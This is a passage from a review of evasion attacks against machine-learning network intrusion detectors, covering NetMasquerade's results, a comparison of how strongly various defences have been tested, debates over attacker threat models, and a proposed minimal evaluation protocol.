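Tramèr and colleagues found that researchers often reused an adaptive attack built against an earlier defence without changing it for the new one. Other tests stopped the attack's search for evasive inputs too early or gave the search a poor goal. Athalye and colleagues list several results that should make a tester suspicious, some of which appear in network intrusion studies.

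The single-step attack FGSM beat the multi-step attack PGD against LARAR, although PGD should be at least as strong. Nasir and colleagues leave tests against new adaptive attacks to future work.

Giving the attacker more freedom should not make the attack less successful. In Atif and Ali's stress test, XGBoost detected 45% of attacks at strength 0.2 but 70% at strength 0.4. Their formula moved every flow by exactly the stated amount. An attacker who could move flows by up to 0.4 could also choose 0.2, so the detection rate against that attacker would be at most 45%.

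An adaptive attack should also make progress towards its goal. The two attacks on AMDS failed to lower its suspicion score, which might mean that the score is very hard to lower or that the search was poor. Tramèr and colleagues recommend simple attacks, partly because their failures are easier to explain. The researchers often needed to target only one or two parts of a complicated defence.

### NetMasquerade

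The clearest adaptive test of traffic detectors is NetMasquerade, an attack by Liu and colleagues. The attacker knows nothing about the model, its features or its training data, but has public recordings of harmless traffic and can send test traffic to see whether the detector blocks it. NetMasquerade uses this feedback to learn how to make malicious flows resemble harmless ones with few changes.

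Liu and colleagues tested six detectors on 12 kinds of malicious traffic, including scans, floods, botnets and encrypted web attacks. The detectors were Whisper and Kitsune; FlowLens and NetBeacon, which run on network switches; and two neural networks that use ordinary traffic features. The table shows the average share of malicious flows that escaped detection with NetMasquerade and with two simpler attacks that made the same number of changes at random.

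| Detector | Random timing | Random timing and extra packets | NetMasquerade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 11% | 52% | 98.8% |
| FlowLens | 18% | 53% | 97.2% |
| NetBeacon | 19% | 39% | 98.1% |
| Recurrent network, basic features | 13% | 45% | 97.8% |
| Neural network, CICFlowMeter features | 22% | 50% | 96.3% |
| Kitsune | 12% | 42% | 91.8% |

The paper's text gives 99.1% for Kitsune, but the 12 individual results average 91.8%. The abstract's overall average of 96.65% is also consistent with the lower figure.

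Fu and colleagues designed Whisper to resist evasion and reported that it stayed about 90% accurate when they mixed harmless packets into attacks. In Liu and colleagues' tests, Whisper's apparent robustness depended mainly on the attack. They prepared Han and colleagues' attack using Kitsune's features rather than Whisper's, and it got 58% of flows past Whisper. Amoeba, an earlier attack that also learns from feedback, got 96% through, but it needs the receiving computer to reassemble the packets.

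These rates count every malicious flow that escaped, including any that the detector would have missed even without the evasion. Such flows probably explain little of the result, since only 11% escaped Whisper when their timing was changed at random. For two kinds of flood, Liu and colleagues checked that the altered traffic used almost the same bandwidth as the original. Three of them had worked on Whisper, so the test was not fully independent, but they knew the system well and had no obvious reason to make it look weak.

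The attacker's need for feedback is a more important limitation. Fu and colleagues designed Whisper to read a copy of the traffic, so it blocks nothing by itself. The 98.8% figure therefore applies when an operator connects Whisper to a system that drops or slows the flows it flags. If Whisper only alerted analysts, the attacker would have to learn from some other signal or practise on a private copy of Whisper.

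### Defences tested against NetMasquerade

Liu and colleagues also added BARS, the certification method that gives each feature its own noise level, to Whisper and to the recurrent network. NetMasquerade still had a high success rate on all eight datasets they tried, and on some the rate was higher than without BARS. They suggest that the noise made the detectors less accurate.

This is consistent with the certificates, because inserting a few packets can move feature values well outside the region they cover. Liu and colleagues argue that adversarial training on feature lists would fail for a similar reason, but they tested only BARS.

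They propose training on altered packets, certifying the model against changes such as the number of inserted packets, and randomly varying the model while it runs. They did not test any of these defences against NetMasquerade. CertTA is similar to the proposed certification and covers padding, delay and inserted packets together, so attacking it with NetMasquerade could indicate how well that proposal would work.

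### Other attacks on named defences

Few other published attacks target named network defences. Kumar and colleagues tested their diffusion-based attack on Artifact as well as MANDA. Artifact is the detector by Feinman and colleagues that Carlini and Wagner had already bypassed for images. Its AUROC was up to 0.534 lower under the diffusion-based attack than under conventional attacks, a drop that would leave even a perfect detector slightly worse than guessing. The largest drop for MANDA was half that size.

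Kumar and colleagues did not describe a search aimed at MANDA's two scores, so an attack designed for MANDA might do more damage. But they altered flow features rather than packets, so a real attacker might not be able to produce all of those changes.

### The strongest test each defence has faced

The next table groups defences by the strongest test they have faced:

- **Replayed** means that the attack did not search against the defended system.
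- **Traffic-space** means that the attack altered real packets but did not adapt to the defence.
- **Adaptive** means that the defence's developers ran a search against the defended system.
- **Independent adaptive** means that a different team did so.

Standard attacks such as PGD count as adaptive if researchers reran them on the defended model. This is a lenient standard, since Tramèr and colleagues broke defences that had passed such tests.

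| Defence | Strongest test | What the attack altered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alatawi's adversarially trained ensemble | Replayed | Feature lists | 3% evaded |
| Debicha and colleagues' 13 sub-detectors | Replayed | Feature lists | 26–40% evaded |
| Daily retraining | Replayed | Feature lists | 0–14% missed under PGD |
| TIKI-TAKA's query detector | Replayed | Feature lists | About 5% evaded |
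| Bunzel and Siwakoti's timing-error detector | Replayed | Packet data in memory | 0.3% not flagged |
| Removing or masking features by Perturb-ability Score | Traffic-space | Packets | 0% evaded |
| Han and colleagues' feature reduction | Traffic-space | Packets | Evasion more than halved in most cases |
| Homoliak and colleagues' training on obfuscated attacks | Traffic-space | Packets | Over 93% detected for 16 of 17 unseen settings, 65% for the other |
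| Training on A2PM examples | Adaptive | Feature lists | Random forest stayed 99.9% accurate on CIC-IDS2017 |
| Training on PGD or FENCE examples | Adaptive | Feature lists | All altered botnet flows detected |
| LARAR | Adaptive | Feature lists | 67–69% attack success |
| TIKI-TAKA's voting | Adaptive | Feature lists | Attack success fell by 17 points on average |
| AMDS | Adaptive | Feature lists | 4% attack success, about the same as without AMDS |
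| MANDA | Adaptive, against one of its two tests | Feature lists | AUROC of 0.98 |
| Whisper | Independent adaptive, with three shared authors | Packets | 98.8% evaded |
| BARS | Independent adaptive | Packets | Evasion stayed high |

The results can't be used to rank the defences because they come from different datasets and use different definitions of success. A 3% evasion rate under replayed attacks may be weaker evidence of robustness than a 30% rate under a good adaptive attack.

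All six tests in the adaptive group altered feature lists. They may overstate the danger by allowing changes that no packets could produce, or understate it by limiting changes to a small range. The two defences that faced an independent adaptive attack on real packets both did badly. Two cases are too few to conclude that the other defences would fail too, especially since researchers have more reason to publish a successful attack than a failed one.

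The evidence for feature removal has a particularly large gap because none of these studies tested it against an attacker who knew which features remained and could alter real traffic to change them.

### How strong an attacker to assume

Athalye and colleagues argue that a convincing threat model should at least assume the attacker knows the model's structure and training method and can query the model. They also object to artificial limits on the attacker's computing time, because a defence that takes ten seconds to beat is not meaningfully safer than one that takes one second.

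Much of the case for this view is that a defence has to survive attacks that nobody has invented yet. Real attackers may have months to look for weaknesses that a tester with full access can find quickly. Carlini and Wagner add that if an attack with full knowledge fails, one with less knowledge should fail too, so a single strong test can replace many weaker ones. This holds only if the full-knowledge attack is a good one. When a defence hides the model's gradients, an attacker who only queries the model can do better than one who tries to follow the gradients.

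Researchers who study real networks often disagree with assuming that attackers know the defence, since outsiders rarely have that much knowledge or feedback. Apruzzese and colleagues worry that unrealistic studies could lead defenders to spend money on the wrong problems, or to dismiss machine-learning detectors as unreliable when they are not.

elShehaby and Matrawy go further in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*. They cite another paper by Apruzzese and colleagues, written with people from industry, which found no real attacker who had used gradients to craft an evasion. They also reviewed three of the most practical attacks in the literature and found a problem with each:

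- Random padding needs no knowledge of the detector, but it can make traffic easier to detect.
- Watching response times or processor use needs no access to verdicts, but these signals are unreliable.
- Training a substitute model avoids queries, but the attack they reviewed assumed that the attacker had half of the target's training data.

They nevertheless accept that such attacks could be very damaging. They chose a full-knowledge attacker for their own retraining experiments, because a defence that withstands a very strong attacker should also withstand weaker ones.

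NetMasquerade weakens the argument that evasion is impractical against detectors that block traffic automatically, because it needs no inside knowledge of them. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether an attacker can see what the detector blocks.

The two views also imply different tests. If a defence must withstand an attacker who knows everything about it, researchers should give the attacker the complete system and report the worst result they can find. To estimate present risk, they should use an attacker who alters real packets, guesses some of the features and gets little or no feedback. They should also compare evasion with easier options, such as guessing passwords more slowly or stealing one by email.

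A defence that fails the first test may still be useful for years against ordinary criminals. But its developers should describe it as protection against attackers with limited knowledge of the defence, and operators should know what happens if attackers learn more. Passing only the second test is little evidence that a defence would stop a determined attacker.

### A minimal test

A reasonable test could include both kinds of attacker without becoming very expensive:

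1. **State a claim that someone could disprove.** For example: "The system detects at least 90% of password guesses with up to 2,000 bytes of padding and four seconds of delay, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, even if the attacker knows the model and its features."
2. **Finish the defence first.** The developers fix the model, features and alert threshold before the final attack. If they change anything afterwards, they run the attack again.
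3. **Measure ordinary performance.** They report detection and false positives on unaltered traffic, next to an undefended detector set to the same false-positive rate. Carlini and Wagner suggest reporting detection at 1% false positives, but a busy network needs a much lower rate.
4. **Replay known attacks.** This is a cheap first check. A defence that fails it needs no further testing, but passing it proves little.
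5. **Attack the complete system with full knowledge.** The tester alters real traffic, extracts the features again and confirms that the attack still works. At least one search should use only verdicts or scores, in case the gradients are misleading.
6. **Check the attack.** More steps and larger changes should produce at least as many evasions. With no limit on changes to a feature list, success should approach 100%. Real traffic may stop short of that, because the attacker cannot control everything, and the tester should then identify what prevented the remaining evasions.
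7. **Repeat the test with less knowledge.** One attacker knows some of the features and gets no feedback. Another sees only whether the system blocks each flow, and the tester reports how many probes that attacker used.
8. **Let someone else try.** The developers release the code, the trained model and the altered traffic so that another team can attack the defence.

When a test includes several attacks, the way researchers combine the results also matters. Athalye and colleagues recommend counting a sample as lost if any of the attacks succeeds on it:

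worst-case success = (1/*n*) Σ max_*a* *s*_*a*(*x*_*i*), summed over *i* from 1 to *n*

Here *n* is the number of attack flows, and *s*_*a*(*x*_*i*) is 1 if attack *a* hides flow *x*_*i* and 0 otherwise. Suppose padding hides 30 of 100 password guesses and delay also hides 30, with 10 hidden by both. Each attack has a success rate of 30%, but the worst-case rate is 50%. The 50% rate applies to an attacker who can find out which change works for each guess. An attacker with no feedback has to choose without knowing, so that attacker's success rate may be closer to 30%.
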